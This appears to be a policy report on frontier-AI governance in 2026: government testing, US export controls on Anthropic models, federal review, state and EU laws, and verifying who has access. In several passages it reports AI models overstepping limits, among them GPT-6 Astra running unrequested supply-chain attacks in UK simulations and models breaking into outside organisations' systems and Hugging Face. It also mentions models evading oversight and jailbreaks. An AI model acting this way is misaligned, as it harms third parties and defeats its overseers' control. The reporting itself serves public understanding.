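A developer can also decline to take part. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports in September that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It would have been Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The institute did test new models from both companies before their releases in November, but the refusals show how little it could do if a company kept it out.

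Officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations days after President Trump signed an executive order on AI security in June, according to Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*. The centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this could lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the industry, while others hope it will bring more money and attention.

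### Two British tests

In April 2026, the British institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

On such a long task, a fairly small improvement in reliability can turn an occasional success into a regular one. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 30% of its attempts would have about a 96% chance of completing each step (0.963^32 ≈ 0.30). With a 99% chance per step, it would finish 72%. The 30% estimate is also rough because it comes from only ten attempts, and the true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

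The institute tested in simulation whether a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra would take unauthorised actions with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Without being asked to, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Supply-chain attacks reach their victims through software or suppliers they trust.

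OpenAI's own forbidden-target test had suggested the opposite, since Sol often attacked and Astra never did. The institute counted completed attacks, so a more skilled model would score higher even if both models tried equally often. The scenarios also differed, and Astra may behave well in one and badly in the other. Either way, OpenAI's result was too narrow to show that Astra would keep to its assigned targets. The institute reported its result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra.

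### The June export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected Glasswing partners on 9 June. On 12 June, the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

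The export rules treat anyone who is not a citizen or lawful resident of the United States as foreign. The order therefore covered people working in the country on temporary visas, including some of Anthropic's staff. By its terms, it also covered the British officials who had just tested Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every customer. American companies whose software automatically sent requests to Fable could also lose a working service.

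The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic was right, the order did little to keep foreign attackers from getting this particular help.

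The government's case is stronger if the report was a warning of worse to come. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic considered the version with fewer safeguards too dangerous for the public. If users could easily remove Fable's safeguards, they would have something close to that version. But nobody had shown that they could, and Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help.

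Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk. When lawmakers asked who did such evaluations, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may have reached that view only after the order, but CAISI has published no evaluation that would confirm or rule this out.

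### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Kessler said these letters do not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

The letter cited two legal provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. It fits badly because the letter applied to every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It fits better, but it still applies only if there is an export.

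*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, doubts that access to the model is an export. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Giving a foreign engineer the model's weights would probably qualify. But a customer who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, not the weights, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has treated cloud computing as a service that the rules do not cover.

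The rules exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Commerce could argue that a rival can use enough of a model's answers to train a similar model, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing, but it would be odd to treat the possibility of laborious copying as an export for AI models and not for ordinary software. The essay describes the legal basis as novel and uncertain, and one company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on 23 June.

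The legal doubts made little difference to customers, because Anthropic complied with the order at once despite objecting to it. A government can close an access channel for weeks on a legal theory that might later fail in court.

### How access returned

On 26 June, Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that there were about 100. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, for users the government had approved.

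Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Commerce's letter said that exports of either model no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). S&P Global's description of the restriction as only partially reversed is therefore wrong about the licence, but it is closer to the truth about who could use Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government before readmitting its other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign.

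In the post that announced the end of the controls, Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It said it would assign technical staff to help the partners with testing and would notify the government of significant jailbreaks. Some of this was not new, since the company had already worked with government testers for nearly two years.

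### The request to limit GPT-5.6 Sol

The government limited OpenAI's next release without issuing an order. On 26 June, OpenAI offered the GPT-5.6 series, including its flagship, Sol, to a "small group of trusted partners". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI said the government had asked it to delay the wider release. OpenAI confirmed the request in its announcement. The reason is less certain, but it reportedly concerned cybersecurity, as in Anthropic's case.

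OpenAI complied, but said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It described Sol's safeguards as its most robust so far and was presumably willing to release the model more widely. Sol later became available to the public with ordinary refusals. OpenAI was formally free to refuse the request, but it had good reason to agree because a competitor had lost its newest product overnight two weeks earlier.

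### Federal review before release

Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June, a week before Fable's launch. It directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government may then choose those partners together.

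Under the order, participating developers would give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, which would usually come later. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer could take part and give the government only two days. An earlier draft would have given it 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Under its terms, the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence.

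On 4 August, officials briefed selected companies on the finished framework, which they decided not to publish. The companies that attended agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models. The administration later refused to release key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

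The framework is voluntary, but the government can pressure companies that refuse to take part. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists procurement, research funding and export controls among the government's means of pressure. Kessler said more bluntly in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process.

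### What this does to a developer's own threshold

| Model | The developer's plan | What the government changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Sell it to the public | Foreigners barred, so Anthropic suspended it for everyone |
| Mythos 5 | Supply selected Glasswing partners | The same, then access for about 100 US organisations |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A wider release | A small group of partners first |
| Covered frontier models | Choose partners and dates alone | Offers to test first and help choose partners |

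In the United States, a developer's release threshold now works more like a minimum requirement, because a model that passes it may still have to wait for the government. The government's own threshold is classified, so a developer can plan a launch around its published framework and then learn that the order covers its model, without being allowed to read the reasons. The order's test measures only cyber abilities, so a model that is dangerous only in biology might not be covered.

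Developers may also become less open with government testers. CAISI is part of the department that issued the June order, so a developer that gives it a model without safeguards could be supplying the evidence for a ban. Given Kessler's remark, refusing to cooperate could be worse for the developer, but a company can cooperate and still give CAISI less testing time or a less revealing version of the model.

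Internal use mostly falls outside the new process. Timing under the review framework depends on the release to trusted partners, so a developer could let its staff use a covered model for months before the government saw it. The June order, by contrast, did restrict internal use at Anthropic by barring foreign employees.

The government may also want access for organizations that a developer would turn away. The executive order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Many of these organizations would struggle to meet Anthropic's security requirements. If officials recommended a rural hospital as a trusted partner, the developer would still need evidence that the hospital could protect its accounts.

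The NSA has a conflict of interest. It decides which models are covered, and according to the Center for AI Safety, the Financial Times reported that the agency was using Mythos for cyberattacks. An agency that attacks other countries' computers benefits from having a model before those countries can use it to repair their systems. The NSA might not delay a release for this reason, but outsiders could not tell if it did, because the test is classified.

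### Should a government have a veto?

The main argument for a veto is that a developer should not make the final decision about a risk that falls mostly on other people. A hospital hit by an AI-assisted attack, for example, may never have been the developer's customer. Governments also have classified information about attackers. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

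His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give covered models to the NSA before deployment. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine them for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. Developers would generally have to adopt its recommendations before deploying a model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy without waiting for the review. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous model that the government had not finished reviewing.

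Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. It objected that the June order met none of these conditions. It also argued that no developer could release any model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone.

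Some critics dislike the voluntary version for similar reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. The secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. A federal judge found in August that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism in the Pentagon dispute. There is no evidence that the June order had the same motive, but because the test is classified, a company that suspected retaliation would have trouble proving it.

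An American veto would also not cover many of the models that worry American officials. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. In the summer, the Chinese company 360 claimed to have a tool that matched Mythos's cyber abilities. If such claims are true, holding back an American model gives defenders less extra time to fix vulnerabilities, and it also denies them the model.

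These objections count more against a secret veto than against Gottheimer's kind of review. A law that required a deadline, published criteria and written reasons would have prevented most of what went wrong in June. It would need better-funded testers than the United States has now, and it could do nothing about foreign models.

Allied governments share the concern about cyberattacks. In the summer, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries jointly warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months". But the US government can decide their access to models for them. The June order cut off their companies as completely as Russia's. Details of the August framework go only to participating companies, and it was unclear whether any of the trusted partners would be foreign, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

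The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reports that the European Union has opened talks with the same developers and that a British regulator says it is watching. If each government gained its own veto, a developer that wanted a single worldwide launch would have to wait for the slowest government. It could instead launch country by country, but defenders in the slower countries would then get the model last, while attackers anywhere could try to steal it or buy access in countries that already had it.

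## What the law requires for models that are not public

The June export order restricted who could use two models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed broader laws on frontier models. These laws mostly let developers choose their users, but require them to explain how they manage severe risks, do what they have described, and report certain information to the authorities. How far these duties cover a model that the public can't use depends largely on what triggers each duty, whether use by staff counts, and whether government work is excluded.

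### Deployment under the state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party the model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. A preview for a single vetted company is therefore a deployment, since the law has no exception for small or private releases. A model that only employees use is not deployed. The access OpenAI gave evaluators in November would probably fall under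 the exception for evaluation.

A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a model. The report, which can be a system card, gives the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law therefore required Anthropic to publish a report when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to its first partners, even though the public couldn't use the model. OpenAI would not have needed to publish one for GPT-6.1 Astra if it never supplied the model to a customer.

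New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use almost the same definition of "deploy". An earlier version of the New York bill, from the New York State Legislature, also counted using a frontier model as deploying it, so a developer would have deployed a model by giving it to its own staff. The governor negotiated amendments and signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended wording, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

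### Use by the developer's staff

All three state laws still require a large developer to publish a framework describing how it reviews risks and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", though none of the laws defines "extensively". The framework must also cover both the protection of unreleased weights and the catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

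The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but it can be fined for breaking the framework it publishes. This makes a precise promise legally riskier than a vague one. A company that promises to review internal use before the hundredth employee gets access could clearly break that promise, whereas a promise to review it "as appropriate" carries little risk of a fine.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The phrase "any assessment" leaves some doubt about what a developer must send if it has made none, although its own framework should commit it to making some. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. California's legislators removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million,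 according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

The states differ mainly in timing and penalties. The Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as passed by the state Senate.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
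| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The penalty alone is unlikely to change a decision about a valuable model, though a public lawsuit might.

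New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Because the rule covers developing and operating, it can apply to a model used only internally. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but not its models or their users.

Employees can sometimes tell the state more than their company does. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. New York's act has no such protection. SB 53 also requires an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists these three requirements as ways Illinois goes beyond California, but the difference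 between the two laws is smaller than it suggests.

### Which dangers count

The state laws define catastrophic risk more narrowly than most readers would expect. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
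- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The second item may not cover the kind of misuse that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview. It would cover an attack that the model runs by itself. But if a criminal directs each step, the model is acting with human oversight, so the risk may fall outside the definition even if the damage exceeds $1 billion.

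The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of the weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get past monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April, which did no known damage, would not have met the definition.

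### Government customers

The three state laws exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk, but they still apply to models supplied to the government. Supplying a new model to a defence agency requires a transparency report, because the agency is a third party. The developer could leave a lawful military cyberattack out of its risk assessment, but it would still have to consider the chance that a spy steals the model from the agency and uses it for terrorism.

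California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a contract required a developer to keep a model's existence secret, the developer could argue that it need not publish a report. New York has no equivalent clause, but both states let developers redact reports to protect national security. None of these exclusions mentions foreign governments or a state's own police.

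### Audits and voluntary verification

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. The audits begin in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The requirement depends on the company's status, so a large developer needs an audit even in a year when it releases nothing.

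The auditor checks whether the developer complied with its framework and the related reporting duties, including those on internal use. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment must not depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, although the developer can require it to read them on site and forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

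Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law creates a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI models, and it takes effect in January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify these organisations, according to the office's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. AB 1405, signed on the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

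SB 813 does not require a developer to have a model assessed, whether the model is released or only used internally. A developer could choose to have a certified organisation examine a model before its own staff used it. According to the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025), an early version of AB 1405 set minimum standards for audits required by other state laws. Rules of that kind affect who may do an audit and how, but do not require anyone to have one.

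### The European Union

Most duties that the EU's AI Act sets for developers of general-purpose models depend on "placing on the market". Article 3 defines this as first making a model available on the Union market. That means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. A private preview for one German company would qualify, because the definition does not require a public offer. Supplying the model only to companies in the United States normally would not qualify.

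Recital 97, in the explanatory preamble to the EU AI Act, exempts a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, so the largest developers' newest models would generally fall into this category.

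The same recital treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Under Article 3, putting a system into service can include supplying it for the developer's own use in the Union. Suppose engineers in Dublin use an unreleased model, through an internal coding agent, to maintain a product sold across Europe. The Commission could argue that the Act covers the model because the work is essential to the product. The developer could reply that a recital cannot add duties to those in the articles, and that Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That reply is convincing if the engineers are running an experiment, but much less convincing if they have used the model for everyday work for months.

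Developers can voluntarily use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories promise to write a framework and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market. They also promise to continue developing, supplying or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This second promise covers models that a developer uses but has not released, although the report is due only before a model is placed on the market. The AI Office receives the full report, while the public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

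Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to private suppliers as well as armies. Because the purpose must be exclusive, a company that supplies the same model to an army and to banks still has duties for the banks' version. The exclusion refers to AI systems but not to general-purpose models, so there is some doubt about whether it covers a model built only for an army.

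The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, so the Commission has far more leverage than an American state.

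### How OpenAI and Anthropic write the duties down

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the framework that California's SB 53 requires. In the EU, OpenAI describes it as the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework, so the regulator there can see more than the public does.

This legal document contains weaker commitments than the voluntary Preparedness Framework in several respects. Its second and third tiers for cyberattacks closely match the Framework's High and Critical levels, but it does not attach a fixed set of safeguards to each tier or explicitly require development to halt at the highest one. Models may be "approved for continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies a check, but the document does not specify what must stop if a model fails it.

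OpenAI's framework also covers internal use narrowly. For the internal models it covers, OpenAI applies its risk process only "with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". SB 53 gives such circumvention as one example of catastrophic risk from internal use. An employee who used an unreleased model to design a biological weapon would pose another, even if the model did not evade oversight. OpenAI's staff screening and monitoring would help against such an employee, but its risk process seems to cover fewer risks than the law asks it to address.

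In other respects, OpenAI commits to more in the legal document. The document's threshold for harm is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. It covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework, and has tiers for loss of control, although OpenAI calls most of these exploratory. OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, assess the framework at least once a year, and publish material changes with reasons within 30 days.

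SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has given that role to the Frontier Governance Framework. The rule that may have required OpenAI to halt all development of GPT-6 Astra is in a different document, the Preparedness Framework, so California might be unable to fine the company even if it broke that rule. The state could argue that the two documents should be read together, since OpenAI writes that both describe its practices, or it could rely on the separate ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

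Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 does not bind the company on internal deployments. The law makes this objection more serious, because it requires Anthropic to describe its approach to internal use, and a description without firm commitments might satisfy that requirement while leaving the state little to enforce. However, Anthropic has voluntarily reported more than the law requires. Its August risk report publicly discussed the dangers of internal use, while California requires only a confidential summary.

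### One model under all the laws

Suppose a large developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and never sells it to the public. The developer has 3,000 staff in California, New York, Illinois and Dublin, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. In 2028, it gives the model to its staff, then to 60 vetted firms, one of them French, and finally to an American defence agency. If the laws stay as they are, the duties arise as follows.

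| Date | New users | What the developer must do | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 3,000 staff | Follow its framework on extensive internal use; send the three states confidential summaries of any risk assessment | Nothing about this model |
| 1 April | Outside evaluators | No new report, because evaluation is not deployment | Nothing about this model |
| 1 June | 60 vetted firms | Publish a transparency report; send the EU's AI Office a model report first | The model's existence, intended uses, general restrictions and summaries of its risks |
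| 1 July | One defence agency | Publish another report if the agency's version is substantially modified | Possibly nothing, after redactions |
| After the yearly audit | None | Publish the Illinois audit within 30 days of receiving it | A summary and a redacted report |

For the three months before June, 3,000 people could use the model without the developer having to tell the public that it existed. If the firms never received the model, that period could last indefinitely. The states would get their summaries, and the audit would check the developer's compliance, but the published version of the audit might not name the model.

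Because one of the firms is French, the model clearly falls under the AI Act. Without that firm, the developer would owe the AI Office a report only if internal use in Dublin counted as placing the model on the market. The developer's duties under American law would be the same with one customer as with 60. The transparency report must describe general conditions of use, such as a vetting requirement, but it need not name the firms or give their number.

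If the defence agency were the only customer, its access would still count as deployment in the three states, and the developer would have to publish a report, except in California if its federal contract prevented this. Because 60 firms already use the model, the agency's access may add nothing to the public record. A version that refuses fewer requests could count as substantially modified, but the developer decides this using the method in its own framework.

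Suppose someone then steals an account at one of the firms and uses the model for two weeks. If nobody is hurt and no catastrophic harm follows, none of the three states requires an incident report. The developer could lawfully keep what it knew about the unauthorized use to itself unless a contract or another law required disclosure.

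## What outsiders can verify about who has access

Because the laws let developers keep most of their customer lists private, outsiders usually learn who can use a restricted model from what the developer, its customers or its staff choose to reveal. A statement about access can contain up to six claims:

- the model exists
- it has certain abilities
- the developer has admitted certain organisations
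- each organisation meets certain safeguards
- the organisations use the model for certain work
- a certain number of the developer's own staff use it.

Outsiders can confirm that somebody has access much more easily than they can confirm that nobody else does. If a bank announces that it uses Mythos, readers can be fairly sure that it does. But no number of such announcements would show that a developer's list of who has access is complete. The names on it could all be correct even if the developer had left out an intelligence agency.

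The table sorts the claims by who can check them. Evaluators, auditors and some officials have privileged access, meaning they can see evidence that the public can't.

| Claim | Main evidence | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model exists | Announcements, system cards | Publicly checkable once announced; privileged access before that |
| What it can do | System cards, outside evaluations, software repairs | Mostly privileged access; some results publicly checkable |
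| Which organisations are admitted | Partner lists, customers' announcements, procurement records | Publicly checkable for those named; developer's word for the rest |
| Which safeguards each one meets | Help pages, application rules | Rules publicly checkable; developer's word on whether a customer meets them |
| What they do with the model | Developers' logs, software repairs | Developer's word, except for work that customers publish |
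| How widely staff use it | Risk reports, outside reviews, employees' disclosures | Privileged access for some evaluators; otherwise developer's word |

### What each kind of evidence shows

A system card shows that a model exists, but sometimes only after outsiders have started using it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. California's law requires a transparency report by the first day of deployment, so Anthropic presumably regarded those weeks as evaluation, which the law doesn't count as deployment.

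OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promises public results only for "major deployments", which it doesn't define. A preview for ten companies or internal use by thousands of employees might not qualify. For a major deployment, OpenAI promises to describe its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead, as well as the safeguards if the model is beyond the High threshold. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. It doesn't promise to disclose who has the model or how many people use it.

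Outside evaluations are better evidence of what a model can do, but developers often have a say in what the evaluators report. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release with far more access than a customer gets, including a version without guardrails and the model's raw chain of thought. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post. The results may be accurate, but readers can't tell what OpenAI would have refused to let METR publish.

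Anyone can inspect a software repair, which makes repairs unusually good public evidence. For flaws that nobody had fixed by April, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a text. Changing one letter of the text changes the code, and nobody can recover the text from the code. Once Anthropic reveals the details of a flaw, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had those details in April. Until then, outsiders can't check the hash, and even a match doesn't prove that the model found the flaw without help.

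Procurement records show that a public body can buy a service, but often not which version it uses. The public agreement between OpenAI and the General Services Administration, for example, doesn't reveal which agencies have a model with fewer refusals. Lawsuits can reveal more. Anthropic had to explain Claude Gov in court, which is largely how outsiders know that it can't read the Pentagon's prompts.

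Help pages and application rules show what a developer requires of its customers, but not whether a particular customer complies. They can also change quickly, as OpenAI's rules for GPT-6 Astra did within nine days in November, so checking which rules applied on a past date requires an archived copy. Even Anthropic can't confirm everything about its applicants, because it asks them to attest to some security measures, such as background checks on staff.

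Employees are well placed to contradict a false statement about internal use. OpenAI's framework lets OpenAI employees request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, subject to limits for very sensitive information. But employees take a risk when they speak to outsiders. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the firings were justified, they give the researchers' colleagues a reason to tell evaluators less.

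### Mythos

In April, Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners for Mythos Preview: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to "over 40 additional organizations" that build or maintain critical software, but didn't name them. The named partners therefore made up about a fifth of the initial group.

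Some users who weren't on the list became known in other ways. Mozilla revealed within about two weeks that it had used the model to repair Firefox, and Axios reported that the National Security Agency was testing the model. Users identified this way are a skewed sample, because they tend to be companies with good results to announce or agencies that interest journalists. A water company that used the model without announcing it would probably remain unknown.

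Anthropic did not name the organisations it added in the June expansion. After that expansion, the eleven launch partners made up between 5% and 6% of roughly 200 organisations. That total was uncertain because some of the new organisations may have failed Anthropic's security requirements and never started.

Outsiders now know even less about the size of the group. Anthropic's October notice about moving Glasswing members into its verification programme gives neither names nor a total. The term "vetted organisations" describes the procedure Mythos users went through, but doesn't indicate how many organisations passed it.

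An outsider can confirm that JPMorganChase was a launch partner in April, but the partner list doesn't show whether the bank still has access, which version it uses, how many employees can log in or whether Anthropic keeps their prompts. The bank could disclose all of this, but doing so would also tell attackers which accounts to steal.

### Astra's alpha testers

OpenAI revealed less about the first outsiders to get GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities. A spokesperson quoted by Forlini described these "alpha testers" as individuals and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, digital or otherwise, but did not name the organisations. The only user OpenAI identified was the US government, which could mean a civilian cybersecurity agency or the NSA.

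Accenture, IBM and several others joined Daybreak in August, but membership alone doesn't show that a company received Astra with reduced refusals. OpenAI planned to monitor the alpha testers and expand access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". Outsiders couldn't judge the decision to expand access without knowing how many testers there were, how long they used the model or what went wrong.

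### How long disclosure takes

Recent incidents show how long the public can go without knowing that a restricted or unreleased model has reached systems it shouldn't have.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 entered an organisation's systems during a test | January 2026 | August | September |
| Claude models entered three other organisations' systems during tests | From April 2026 | July | 30 July |
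| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July |

In all three rows, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident and only weeks to publish it. A law requiring publication within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened that delay only slightly. Better monitoring and earlier searches of the records would have helped more.

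The long-horizon model that OpenAI paused is a counterexample, because OpenAI knew about the model's misbehaviour for at least several weeks before telling the public on 20 July. Some of that delay may have been sensible while the company tested its new safeguards.

Sometimes the developer isn't the first to publish, as when Bloomberg revealed the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview about two weeks after it began.

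### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and can examine its systems over weeks or months, whereas an ordinary tester usually receives a finished model shortly before launch. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as an employee.

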